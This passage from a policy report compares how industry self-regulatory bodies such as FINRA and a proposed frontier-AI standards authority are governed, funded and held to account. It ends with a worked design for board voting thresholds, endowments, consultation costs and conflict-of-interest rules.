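| Mid-size firms (151 to 499) | 1 | Mid-size firms elect them |
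| Small firms (up to 150) | 3 | Small firms elect them |
| Floor traders, independent dealers or insurers, and investment companies | 3 | The board appoints them |
| Public | At least 11 | The board appoints them |
| Chief executive | 1 | Comes with the job |

On a board of 22, a motion needs 12 votes if everyone attends. The 11 public governors could block any motion by voting together, but would need another vote to pass one. The ten industry governors could not block or pass a motion on their own.

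Attendance can change this. A quorum is a majority of the board that includes at least half of the public governors, and nobody may vote by proxy. If all ten industry governors and the chief executive attended with only six public governors, the industry governors would hold ten of the 17 votes. If only five public governors came, the board could not decide anything. The rule therefore gives the public governors a second way to block a decision, by staying away, but does not guarantee them a majority at a meeting.

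FINRA's board appoints public governors for three-year terms from candidates that its Nominating Committee recommends. Public governors hold at least half of that committee's seats, and the chief executive cannot sit on it. Brokerage firms elect seven governors, and investors have no vote.

PIABA, an association of lawyers who represent investors in disputes with brokers, sees a weakness in this process. Its *FINRA Governance Review* argues that public governors who share the industry's perspectives and biases may defend the public less vigorously. On an evenly split Nominating Committee, a single public governor who sided with the industry would give it control of the nominations. In 2017 the association criticised public governors' ties to the financial industry, as InvestmentNews' *Finra needs to get serious about its pledge to protect investors* (2017) reported. PIABA's members make their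 living from that work, so they are hardly neutral, but anyone can check their point about the committee against the by-laws.

The definition of a public governor is also fairly loose. It excludes people who worked for a broker within the past year or still have a material business relationship with one, so someone who left a brokerage firm 13 months ago could qualify. The public governors named in FINRA's 2025 report include two former directors of the SEC's trading division, a retiree from the accounting firm PwC and a representative of the Texas teachers' pension fund. People with these backgrounds know how to spot problems, and pension funds need honest brokers just as individual savers do. But former regulators and accountants may share the industry's assumptions about what is reasonable.

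*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, a July 2026 article by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, discusses a related problem called "composition drift". The public representatives' conflicts of interest change over time, and the board's attention moves away from the public's priorities even though the number of public seats stays the same. A rule that only sets the number of public seats cannot prevent this. Requiring a longer gap between leaving the industry and serving as a public governor would help, as would letting an outside group choose some of the public governors.

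### What the SEC adds

FINRA has to submit its rules to the SEC, which publishes each proposal for comment and then decides whether to approve the major ones. In November 2020, for example, FINRA proposed extra obligations for firms with a record of misconduct, and the SEC asked for comments (SEC, 2020). FINRA amended the proposal twice before the SEC approved it in the summer of 2021 (*Order Approving a Proposed Rule Change*, 2021). Fee changes go through the same filing process. The SEC also examines FINRA's budget, governance, pay and regulatory work, and Congress's auditors check how well the SEC does this.

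Critics of a FINRA rule can therefore take their objections to an agency that FINRA does not control, while people who comment on the Frontier Model Forum's jailbreak framework can appeal only to the Forum and its members.

But the process is slow for AI. Approving the misconduct rule took more than eight months, while Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wants an AI standards body to update its tests about every quarter at first. A government supervisor for AI would probably have to approve the general rules and leave individual tests to the body's staff, which would give the staff much discretion.

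### How strict FINRA is

The misconduct rule allowed FINRA to designate a firm as "restricted" and require it to set money aside in a special account. FINRA's *Department of Enforcement v. Reid & Rudiger LLC* (2026) explains the process. Each year FINRA counts six kinds of warning signs, including regulatory actions, customers' successful claims, and employees who came from firms FINRA has expelled. It divides each count by the number of people registered at the firm during the past year and compares the result with a threshold for firms of that size. For example, a firm with 15 such people reaches the threshold for settled cases against its staff if they have three such cases in total. Broadly, a firm must reach at least two of the six thresholds before FINRA considers restricting it.

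A firm that FINRA selects for the first time then has 30 days to dismiss enough people to fall below the thresholds. If it does, the review ends for that year. A firm can use this option only once.

Since June 2023, FINRA has also been able to show the restricted label on BrokerCheck, its public database for investors. Rozen (2024), in *Despite Rule Change, Finra's BrokerCheck Tags No Restricted Firms*, reported that nine months later no firm had the label. SLCG Economic Consulting had searched the records of nearly 3,400 active firms. According to Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI*, SLCG identified at least 13 firms that it thought should have received the label. FINRA declined to tell Rozen whether it had restricted any firm and said that its evaluation process "is ongoing".

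SLCG often testifies for investors in lawsuits, so it has some interest in finding FINRA too lenient. But the label is public, so SLCG's main finding is easy to check, and FINRA did not deny the finding. The rule may also have worked in a way that the database does not show. Lawyers for brokerage firms told Rozen that their clients had avoided the label, and in 2022 some firms dismissed brokers with bad records to stay below the thresholds. The rule was partly meant to have this effect, but the dismissed brokers could look for work elsewhere, and their former firms' customers never saw a warning.

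FINRA has since restricted at least one firm, Reid & Rudiger of New York, which it designated in February 2026 and ordered to set aside $133,000. The firm asked for a hearing, and a FINRA hearing officer upheld the decision on 29 June. FINRA had already expelled the nine-broker firm on 17 June for trading excessively in customers' accounts, which cost them millions of dollars, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA boots small New York B-D from industry over churning* (2026).

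Other evidence suggests that FINRA is harder on small firms than on large ones. Formal disciplinary actions against small firms rose by more than 90% after 2020, while those against large firms fell by about 32%, according to an article by defence lawyers quoted in InvestmentNews' *Small B-Ds still get plenty of FINRA's ire*. The lawyers did not claim that FINRA deliberately targeted small firms, which may have broken more rules. Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, has argued that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to comply. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA of favouring the firms that fund it.

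FINRA's disciplinary actions fell by 22% in 2025, to 431. InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* (2026) links the fall to the Trump administration's lighter approach to regulation, but notes that enforcement has been declining for a decade. Government supervision does not make a self-regulatory organisation strict if the government itself prefers light regulation.

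FINRA can and does punish misconduct. In 2025 it barred 187 people from the industry, suspended another 235, and ordered $17.1 million in restitution to customers. It also suspended four firms and expelled one. An AI body, however, would mostly deal with a few very large companies, and the evidence on FINRA is weakest for companies of that kind.

### From Hassabis's essay to the Standards Authority

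On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, called for an American standards body for frontier AI, modelled on an organisation like FINRA and under federal oversight. It would work as follows:

1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks and updates them regularly. A model that scores above certain thresholds counts as frontier.
2. Developers of frontier models voluntarily submit them for review up to 30 days before release.
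3. The body tests the models for dangerous abilities, for example in cyberattacks and biology, and for signs of deception. Federal agencies and national laboratories help where national security is concerned.
4. Once the tests have proved reliable, a model must pass them before its developer can release it in the United States.

Most of the body's funding would probably come from the industry, because it would need expensive staff and computing power. It would at first develop its tests in consultation with AI companies, but should eventually write its own and keep them secret so that developers cannot train their models to pass them. If the situation became serious enough, the body could even coordinate a slowdown in AI development.

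Hassabis wants the board to include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and modify. His essay does not specify how many seats they would have or who would choose them, and it does not mention seats for unions, consumer groups or human rights organisations. Hassabis writes that society as a whole must help answer the economic and philosophical questions that AI raises, but he treats the board's work as mainly technical. Deciding how much risk is acceptable before a release is not purely technical, and the people who would bear the risk have a claim to take part in the decision.

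The proposal quickly won support from other technology executives, including Satya Nadella of Microsoft, while Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful. But the heads of the three companies now planning SAFA disagreed about government's role. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compared each one's preferred model to an existing institution. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a federal agency that could block a release immediately, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft. Hassabis wanted a body like FINRA. Altman favoured an American-led international forum like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which would certify countries and companies. In this comparison, none of the three preferred a body with no government supervisor.

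The White House considered its own version. Bloomberg reported in July, citing unnamed sources, that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for a self-regulatory body under the SEC and that the White House chief of staff was reviewing it. The plan then stalled. Stan attributes this to a lack of support inside the administration. The fullest account, 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, attributes it to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Both explanations come from the same article in The Information, which relied on unnamed sources. Both may be true, since opposition from two prominent executives could easily have weakened White House support for the plan. The White House then reportedly told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before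 the government took any further step.

On 12 September Amodei publicly called on AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. The three companies had already begun talking, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*, which again cited unnamed sources. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with the other two on an idea that came from Hassabis's proposal.

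On 24 September, The Information reported that the companies would proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by early 2027. Nine days earlier, OpenAI had confirmed only that the companies were working together. The name, the launch date and the decision to forgo government oversight all come from unnamed sources.

SAFA would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, and set qualifications for independent auditors. It would also turn AI companies' voluntary promises into specific standards, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does some of this testing, but some members doubted that it had the resources to do more.

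The group was also considering candidates for chief executive, chair and other senior posts, including Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump White House on AI until June 2026; Arati Prabhakar, who ran science policy in the Biden White House; former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice; and the investor David Friedberg. Possible science advisers were Beth Barnes, who heads the evaluation group METR, and the researcher Paul Christiano. 金融界 reports that the companies had approached Krishnan about becoming chief executive, but 李 cautions that the companies had not contacted everyone on the list and that some people may no longer be candidates.

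The list includes veterans of three administrations from both parties, but no one known mainly for representing consumers, workers or users. It also shows that SAFA would need to define independence carefully. Christiano advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI. FINRA's definition of an industry governor excludes a broker's independent directors, so if SAFA copied the wording, someone in Christiano's position might not count as an industry representative.

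| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | SAFA, as reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government supervisor | SEC | Federal oversight | None |
| Outsiders on the board | Majority over industry | Technical experts and open-source representatives, number not given | Unclear |
| Money | Compulsory fees | Mostly from industry | Unclear |
| Participation | Required by law | Voluntary, then compulsory | Membership rules undecided |
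| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Exclusion from the US market, once compulsory | Not set out |

### Competitors around one table

A body that three competitors run without a supervisor also raises an antitrust question. American law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they sell or to shut out rivals. Two days before OpenAI confirmed the talks, Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. According to The Straits Times, he accepted that AI needed guardrails but asked "who writes them, who gets to participate".

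Cohere competes with all three companies and would prefer not to have them write its rules. Some of SAFA's tasks would still affect competition directly. SAFA would decide which models need evaluation, and an expensive test would burden a start-up more than Google. Hassabis's proposal avoids part of this problem by exempting models below the frontier threshold, but the threshold could favour the companies that set it. The coordinated slowdown Hassabis mentions would be even riskier legally, because an agreement among competitors to release less is close to what antitrust law was written to prevent.

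Supervision by a public agency could help protect an AI industry body from antitrust claims. In 1975 the US Supreme Court allowed stock exchanges to fix their members' commission rates, which antitrust law would normally forbid, because the SEC had the power to supervise those rates. An AI body without such a supervisor would have a weaker defence, so the companies have a selfish reason to want government involvement. Until they get it, they would be safer if outsiders outnumbered them on the board and any qualified developer could join.

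### The Council on Foreign Relations proposal

Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy wrote while the White House was still considering its version. Nguyen had been chief AI officer at the National Security Agency, Tabassi had been chief AI adviser at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and Duffy works on digital policy at the Council. They accept that a body modelled on FINRA and answerable to the SEC could be reasonable, but they worry most about AI companies paying for their own evaluation.

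They compare this with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks that sold mortgage-backed securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them. An agency that gave low ratings risked losing business to a competitor, and many top-rated securities turned out to be very risky.

The comparison fits some versions of SAFA better than others. If SAFA tested every model itself and charged fixed fees, a company could not switch to a more lenient tester. FINRA works roughly like this, and its fees are compulsory, whereas a bank chooses which agency to pay. But if SAFA only certified auditors and let each company choose and pay one, auditors would again have an incentive to be lenient to win business, a problem GNI already has with its assessors.

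Nguyen and colleagues would therefore divide the work into three parts with separate budgets. Writing the standards, including the definition of "safe", would use no money from AI companies. Companies would pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering group that develops AI benchmarks. Organisations with a record of serving the public would carry out the evaluations. For example, the research institute RAND could contribute its experience with classified work, and the Center for Democracy & Technology could contribute its knowledge of civil rights.

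This is better protection than public seats alone, because the people who write the standards would not be paid by the companies that must meet them. It depends on keeping standards separate from tools, which may be difficult. If the companies pay for the tools, they will influence what anyone can measure cheaply. A standard that requires a test no existing tool can perform may never take effect, however independent its drafters are. The standards writers would need at least enough independent funding to commission a missing test.

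The proposal does not name a source for the neutral money. The amount need not be enormous, since writing standards costs far less than running large-scale tests. The $8.4 million that the Partnership on AI spent in 2024 gives a rough idea of what a modest drafting staff would cost. There are at least four possible sources:

- **Congress** could pay from general taxation. But it would probably have to renew the money regularly, and the administration might want a say in appointments. CAISI's recent history is discouraging. Its director resigned in July after about three months, and the administration had replaced its first choice for the job because he had once worked for Anthropic.
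- **Foundations** could begin quickly and already support research on AI safety. But many technology fortunes depend on the value of AI companies, and grants run out.
- **Allied governments** might contribute in return for seats. They may be reluctant to pay for an American institution, though, and those that pay most would expect most attention.
- **A compulsory levy** on AI companies, collected by the government, would give the body a steady income that no company could withhold. But it would still be money from AI companies, which the proposal rules out.

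The levy seems the best of these in the long run, even though it breaks the proposal's rule. FINRA's experience suggests that whether a firm can refuse to pay matters more than whether the money comes from the industry. But only Congress could impose such a levy, so a body that starts in early 2027 would have to rely on foundations for its standards work or give up on neutral funding for now.

The proposal also ties multiyear funding to model access in a single agreement, so that a company cannot quietly withdraw either. The agreement would cover models that companies use internally and have not released. At present, companies grant access one release at a time, under confidentiality agreements, and can refuse it. Without access, even a well-funded evaluator would have little to evaluate. Such an agreement could work even without government involvement, because courts can enforce contracts.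 It would be most vulnerable when it expired, because a company that declined to renew would withdraw its money and its models at the same time. Staggering the companies' end dates would reduce this risk, since the others would still be committed if one left.

Third, Nguyen and colleagues want seats reserved for allied governments and public-interest organisations, and protected funding for assessments of privacy and other rights. They argue that officials in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo will not accept an American industry-funded body as an international judge, and that the public will not trust one that ignores jobs, privacy and inequality. The seats would bring in groups that Hassabis's essay leaves out. But the proposal does not say how many seats these groups would get, who would choose their representatives or what they could block, so their influence could range from placation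 to partnership on Arnstein's ladder.

Secrecy would limit these members too. A test may reveal how to carry out a cyberattack, so the proposal has three levels of disclosure: public ratings, confidential findings for the company, and classified details of dangerous capabilities. Representatives without a security clearance would vote on someone else's summary. EFF left GNI over a similar problem. SAFA could give clearances to some of its public-interest members, or at least require cleared staff to state whether the summary leaves out anything that might change the vote.

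The proposed authority would train evaluators for stable careers and set conflict-of-interest rules, so that people do not treat jobs there as a step towards working at an AI company. It would also certify a company's testing and monitoring procedures instead of a model on a particular day, because models change after testing. This is sensible because benchmarks go out of date quickly, though a company can follow a good procedure and still release a dangerous model. The authority would have to present its early results as provisional.

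### Whether to start without government

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio accepted the practical case for beginning with voluntary reviews but told Kahn's readers that AI also needs "a clear and precise roadmap" to a compulsory system, along with independent audits. Hassabis plans to make the tests compulsory once they have proved reliable, but he sets no date and does not say who would judge their reliability. Under federal oversight, an agency could make that decision, but SAFA could not make it alone because a private body has no power to keep a model off the American market.

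Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, objects to the lack of public authority. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, ARI argues that developers' expertise should inform the rules, but that developers must not write them alone and government must have the final say. It points out that developers have retreated from earlier safety commitments. SAFA would turn such commitments into standards, but a company that can abandon its own promise may also be able to abandon a standard it helped write, unless leaving SAFA has consequences.

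Someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum gave The Information a more cynical objection. In 李's summary, companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public fears by setting up a new organisation that may not solve anything. The Forum's missing advisory board partly supports this suspicion, and the three companies have not publicly explained why the Forum could not do SAFA's work.

Zuckerberg's and Huang's reported opposition differs because both had questioned the need for new AI regulation at all. Meta also has a commercial interest in the outcome. It did not join the three companies' plan, and SAFA was not expected to evaluate Meta or most open-source developers in its first round, though their models could come under its standards later if they became capable enough. Unlike a government, a voluntary body could not require Meta to take part. According to these reports, Meta's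 opposition helped stop the government from trying to do so.

The main argument for starting anyway is that waiting for a law could mean releasing several more generations of models without common tests. Congress was moving slowly before the November elections, and the White House was not pressing for new rules. A future regulator could also save time by taking over SAFA's test methods, incident reports and trained auditors. Self-regulation came first in American finance too, where brokers had organised and policed their own markets for more than a century before Congress created a government supervisor, the SEC, in 1934.

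That history is also a reason not to wait for supervision to arrive by itself. Congress created the SEC only after the crash of 1929 and the losses that followed. A private body that seems to be working can also make a law look less urgent, and its founders may come to prefer that. This risk would be smaller if the companies committed in advance to accept a public supervisor and supported a bill to create one.

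Starting without government supervision seems better than having no common tests, provided the founders still include other safeguards. Without an act of Congress, they can adopt FINRA's public majority and quorum rule, ban recent AI company staff from public seats, and publish draft by-laws for comment before the launch. They cannot by themselves copy the SEC's role in keeping such rules in place. If the three companies write SAFA's by-laws, they can also give themselves the power to change them, so the public members would need a veto over amendments from the first day.

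## What the cases share, where they differ, and a worked design

The table below gives short answers to the five questions for all seven cases. FINRA stands in for the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), because the companies behind SAFA have not announced who will sit on its board or who will pay for it.

| Body | Who picks the outsiders | What they can block | Who pays, and who can stop | What the public sees | What happened in a dispute |
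|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | No outsider holds a post | Nothing | Member companies, once their commitments end | Papers and an annual report | No dispute on record |
| Partnership on AI | A board with about half its votes from companies | Any board motion, with one ally | Companies and foundations, which can stop giving | Guidance, accounts and case studies | Access Now left, and the Partnership kept its position |
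| GNI | Each outside group picks its own | A favourable finding on a company | Mainly companies, which can leave | The finding, without the assessment | GNI kept its looser standard, and the NYU centre left |
| GIFCT | Mostly the advisory committee itself | Nothing | Member companies | The committee's reports and one reply | The board chose a director without the committee |
| Boards at Google, Axon and OpenAI | The company | Nothing | The company | Little, unless someone resigns or talks to the press | Axon and OpenAI paused their products, under pressure from others too |
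| Meta's Oversight Board | The Board and its trustees, after a first round with Facebook | Meta's decisions on single posts | Meta, which can stop adding money | Rulings, and Meta's replies | Meta changed its rules without the Board's advice |
| FINRA | FINRA's board | Any motion, if the public governors unite | Brokerage firms, which must pay | Draft rules, through the SEC | Critics of a rule can go to the SEC |

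The strongest powers over companies cover narrow subjects, such as individual posts at Meta and government demands at GNI. Public governors at FINRA have a wider remit, but with a federal agency's backing. No outsider in any of the seven cases has a vote on whether an AI company releases a model, which is probably the decision that matters most for safety.

All seven depend heavily on company money, so the companies' share of the budget explains less than how easily a company can stop paying.

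Only Meta has promised to respond publicly to its advisers. This helps outsiders trace its changes to particular advice. Funding may also help, since the Oversight Board has had roughly ten times the Frontier Model Forum's income.

### Evidence from beyond the seven cases

Seven cases are too few to show how often a mixed board works. MSI Integrity's *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020) covers 40 international multistakeholder bodies that set standards affecting human rights, from Fairtrade to GNI. It draws on a decade in which the non-profit, which began as a project at Harvard Law School, interviewed hundreds of people, analysed more than 1,500 pages of procedures and observed meetings.

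Of the bodies that disclose who runs them, 98% had both companies and civil society on the main decision-making board. Only 13% had seats for the people affected, such as farm workers or residents near a mine. MSI Integrity concluded that these bodies are good places to learn and build trust but fail to hold companies to account. They can achieve something while their corporate members want to change, but very little after that.

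This verdict goes somewhat further than the data support. MSI Integrity acknowledges that it could not document effects on the ground for 40 bodies, and it relied heavily on what the bodies publish. The evidence that they are poorly designed for enforcement is therefore stronger than the evidence that they changed nothing. GNI was also the only technology body in the sample, while 40% worked in farming, forestry or fishing.

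Bennett Freeman, who co-founded GNI and sat on its board until 2020, called the verdict premature in Harvard Law School's *Rethinking MSIs*. He argued that the founders had wanted to supplement governments, not replace them, and that it is hard to show that violations were prevented. Freeman is obviously attached to GNI, but he also said its credibility suffers because people think it protects free expression online in general, when it deals only with government demands. An AI body could easily have the same problem. If it tests whether models can help with biological weapons, the public may assume that it has vouched for everything else about them.

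Outsiders' votes may also come too late, because by the time a board votes on a proposal, somebody has already decided what it is about. In early 2024 Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, held 17 interviews with AI policy experts, including current and former congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. In 15 interviews, experts said companies influence policy through agenda-setting, that is, by shaping which problems and solutions officials consider. Direct advocacy came up in 13, influence over academia in ten and control of information in nine.

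One of those experts pointed out that companies need not pay academics to change their minds, because they can support people who already agree with them. Wei and colleagues cite invitations to advisory boards as an example. Such a board could tilt the debate even if every member were sincere and independent.

The interviews show what well-informed people worried about, not how often it happens. Wei and colleagues did not draw a random sample, and they asked only about harmful influence on American policy. Most of their interviewees did not think industry had already captured that policy.

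A study of news coverage is consistent with this. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, June 2026) lists 27 mechanisms of capture and identifies 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. Attempts to shape the public story about AI were among the most common, along with breaches and contested readings of existing law. Seventy-five of the articles came from Reuters, so the count partly reflects what one news agency covers. Birhane and colleagues call the study descriptive and do not claim to measure how much capture there is.

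The evidence on open consultation is more encouraging. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 comments on 40 US government proposals and requests for information about AI. Among comments of equal length, those from businesses contained less evidence than the rest, while those from universities, governments and civil-society groups cited significantly more research and law. If the same holds for industry bodies, a body that never consults outsiders misses evidence that its own members are less likely to provide. But the study counts citations, and a comment with many citations can still be wrong or have no effect.

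Officials may also cite a comment without acting on it. Tran and colleagues report research by Love on 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. In about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a public comment, it made no accompanying change to the binding text. According to Love, agencies acknowledge comments to build a record they can defend in court. A company that promises to reply to its advisers could do much the same for its reputation.

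MSI Integrity's main remedy is public regulation alongside voluntary bodies. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) echoes Stigler's warning that industry can also capture government regulators. A public regulator would therefore need many of the same protections against capture as a private body.

Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) give the most practical guide to the details of those protections in *How to design an AI ethics board*. They divide board design into five choices: the board's responsibilities, its legal structure, its members, how it decides, and its resources. They reason about the options but do not test whether some kinds of board reduce risk more than others. Their examples are a handful of boards that each served a single company, mostly with 10 to 20 members.

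### Paying for the body

Suppose six AI companies set up a joint safety body and each pays $500,000 a year, giving it an annual budget of $3 million. That would make it about as large as the Frontier Model Forum. These figures are assumptions, as are all the prices, voting rules and time limits in the rest of the design.

If one company leaves, the body loses $500,000, or 16.7% of its income. If two leave together, it loses a third. A departure would therefore be serious but survivable, provided the companies do not act as a group.

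An endowment would remove the threat. If the body can spend 4% of the fund each year without running it down, a yearly budget of $3 million requires a fund of $75 million ($3 million ÷ 0.04). Each company would have to pay $12.5 million at the start, the equivalent of 25 years of fees. A 3% payout rate would require $100 million, and a 5% rate $60 million. Large AI companies could afford any of these sums, but they are unlikely to give that much to a body that has not yet done anything.

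Staggered commitments are a cheaper protection. If every company commits for three years and two commitments end each year, no more than $1 million is at risk in any one year. A $1 million reserve would let the staff finish the year's work while they looked for new money. Saving a tenth of the budget each year would build it in a little over three years.

### Counting the votes

Suppose the operating board has 11 seats, six for the companies and five for outsiders. Under a simple majority, the companies can pass anything by voting together. The outsiders' power depends almost entirely on how many votes a major decision needs.

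| Votes needed, out of 11 | Votes that can block | Outsiders the companies must win over | Outsiders who can defect without losing the veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 0 | No veto |
| 7 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 9 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Eight votes looks like the best choice. The blocking minority is then 11 − 8 + 1 = 4, so the outsiders keep their veto even if one of them sides with the companies. At seven votes, they would lose it if one of them did so. At nine, any three companies could also block a decision, and Schuett and colleagues warn that a threshold set too high can bias a board towards inaction.

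The charter should require eight votes for a major decision, however many members attend. If it required only two-thirds of those present and two outsiders missed a meeting, six of the remaining nine votes would be enough, and the companies could pass the decision on their own.

The charter also has to list the major decisions. A sensible list would include the budget, the admission and expulsion of members, the choice of chief executive, and any change to the charter, including this list. Everything else could be decided by simple majority, which would let the five outsiders pass an ordinary motion if one company joined them.

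These vote counts hold only if the outsiders are independent of the companies. If the companies choose the five outsiders, they need only two who will vote with them to reach eight votes. A selection rule like GNI's, under which outside groups pick their own directors, therefore matters as much as the voting threshold.

The companies also keep some power outside the voting rules. Outsiders know that if they block a budget, a company may leave and take a sixth of the income with it, so they will probably use their veto less than they could.

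### Pricing an advisory board

An advisory board of 12 people might cost the following each year.

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fees | 12 people × $20,000 | $240,000 |
| Travel | 12 people × 2 trips × $3,000 | $72,000 |
| Staff support | | $180,000 |
| Total | | $492,000 |

The total is 16.4% of the budget, slightly less than one company's fee. The assumed adviser fee of $20,000 is not extravagant. According to Schuett and colleagues, Axon paid its advisers $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting they attended, or $15,000 for a year with two official meetings, before travel expenses. Members of Meta's Oversight Board reportedly receive six-figure sums, but they work part-time throughout the year and decide cases.

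Staff support is probably what the advisers most need, though it is also the item a company would be most tempted to cut. Without it, the advisers would have to rely on member companies to prepare their papers. Researchers from the Policing Project, a separate organisation, ran meetings and drafted reports for Axon's board.

The advisers could also fill the outside seats on the operating board. Civil-society groups, universities and other outside organisations would choose the 12 advisers, who would then elect five of themselves as directors. Two extra trips a year for those five would add $30,000. This avoids a second selection process, and the other seven advisers would know the work well enough to tell the directors when they are becoming too comfortable with the companies.

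The companies could also endow the advisory board alone. At a 4% payout, $492,000 a year requires an endowment of $12.3 million, or about $2 million from each company. That is a far more realistic request than $75 million. The rest of the body would still depend on fees, but no company could punish the advisers by cutting their budget.

### Consulting on governance and funding

The companies should consult before they sign the charter. The costs below assume that staff time costs $800 a day, which is the $180,000 for staff support divided by 225 working days.

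| Step | Assumed cost | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Publish the draft charter and budget | $32,000, for 15 staff days and $20,000 of legal work | Comments on vague principles |
| 2. State which points are open, which are closed, and why | $2,400, for 3 staff days | Effort wasted on settled questions |
| 3. Pay small groups to take part | $100,000, for 20 groups at $5,000 each | A debate among organisations with policy staff |
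| 4. Allow 12 weeks for comments | No direct cost, but a later charter | Replies only from people who had advance notice |
| 5. Publish the comments | $8,000, for 10 staff days | Selective summaries |
| 6. Publish a reasoned response | $24,000, for 30 staff days | Advice that disappears |

The whole exercise would cost $166,400, or 5.5% of one year's budget, and the body would pay for it once.

The budget belongs in the first step because people rarely comment on figures they have not seen. Facebook left funding out of its 2019 consultation, and that is now the Oversight Board's most serious problem.

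In the second step, the companies should also invite objections to the list of closed points. If agenda-setting matters as much as the experts in Wei's study believed, the companies have the most influence when they choose the questions. They may have good reasons to close some points. For instance, antitrust law may rule out certain agreements, however popular.

The payments to small groups are worth keeping because written consultations favour organisations that can write long documents. They make up 60% of the cost, so a finance director would probably want to cut them first. Tran and colleagues left out 10,452 submissions, mostly because they were too short to contain much evidence, and individuals had sent about 80% of them. That was reasonable in a study of citations, but a body that read its comments the same way would hear very little from ordinary people. Some of the $100,000 could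 therefore pay for interviews with people who won't write a long submission. An independent foundation or a lottery among applicants should choose the 20 groups, because otherwise the companies would be choosing their own critics.

Twelve weeks would give a small charity time to ask its members what they think. The response should print the old and new wording side by side, as Facebook's did, so readers can see whether a comment changed anything. Printing both versions is the best safeguard against the habit Love found in federal agencies. A refusal that gives a reason is also useful, because critics can come back to it when circumstances change.

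### Conflict rules for outsiders

An outsider who is independent when appointed can later develop a conflict of interest. Matt Clifford chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends British public money on high-risk science, and had earlier advised the prime minister on AI. In September 2026 Clifford joined Anthropic to lead its relations with governments outside North America, and intended to keep the ARIA post.

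Officials had learned of the plan on 31 July, according to a letter from the science minister (McDonald, 2026). In August they agreed safeguards under which Clifford would take no part in decisions that could benefit Anthropic and could not use ARIA information to help the company. The public heard about the job on 2 September. Two days later Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, called the arrangement "a clear conflict of interest" in a letter to another minister (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). On 6 September Clifford decided to resign.

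According to Stan's *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (2026), the Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced the resignation, while Clifford presented it as a personal decision to keep his new job from distracting from ARIA's work. Nothing in the published letters suggests that Clifford misused his position. Times Higher Education reported in *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026) that Onwurah still thought questions remained.

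One of Onwurah's questions, whether a conflict can be too large for recusal (stepping aside from particular decisions), applies to any advisory board. McDonald did not answer it directly. Recusal works well for a narrow conflict, such as a grant application from a former student. ARIA funds a lot of research involving AI, so its chair would have had to step aside often. Clifford's conflict would also have restricted the agency itself. While he stayed on until 6 November to hand over, the rules barred ARIA from agreeing any partnership with Anthropic.

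The six-company body could adopt four rules:

- **Disclosure.** Outsiders declare jobs, shares, grants and any talks about future work, and the body publishes the declarations within a week. In the Clifford case officials knew for 33 days before the public did.
- **Recusal.** A member with a conflict leaves the discussion as well as the vote, and the minutes record it. Anyone who would have to miss more than a quarter of the agenda resigns instead.
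- **Fixed terms.** Each outsider serves a single term of four years. Members who hope for reappointment have a reason to please whoever decides on it. The body loses experience this way, but it can stagger the terms so that only a few people leave at once.
- **Later employment.** Outside directors may not work for a member company for a year after they leave.

The last rule would be too harsh for the other seven advisers. They earn $20,000 for part-time work, and a year's ban could cost them many times that because AI companies are major employers in their field. Stepping down on the day they begin talks about a job would be enough. Wei and colleagues similarly argue that limits on civil servants moving to industry must still allow governments to recruit people who understand the technology.

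If a major decision always needs eight votes, a director's recusal has the same effect as a vote against. Another adviser should therefore take that director's seat for the item.

### Philanthropic money

Foundations can bring conflicts of interest too, even though they seem the natural alternative to company money. The United Nations' scientific panel on AI first met in March 2026. It could give governments shared evidence for their policies if it balances independence, expertise and political legitimacy, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*.

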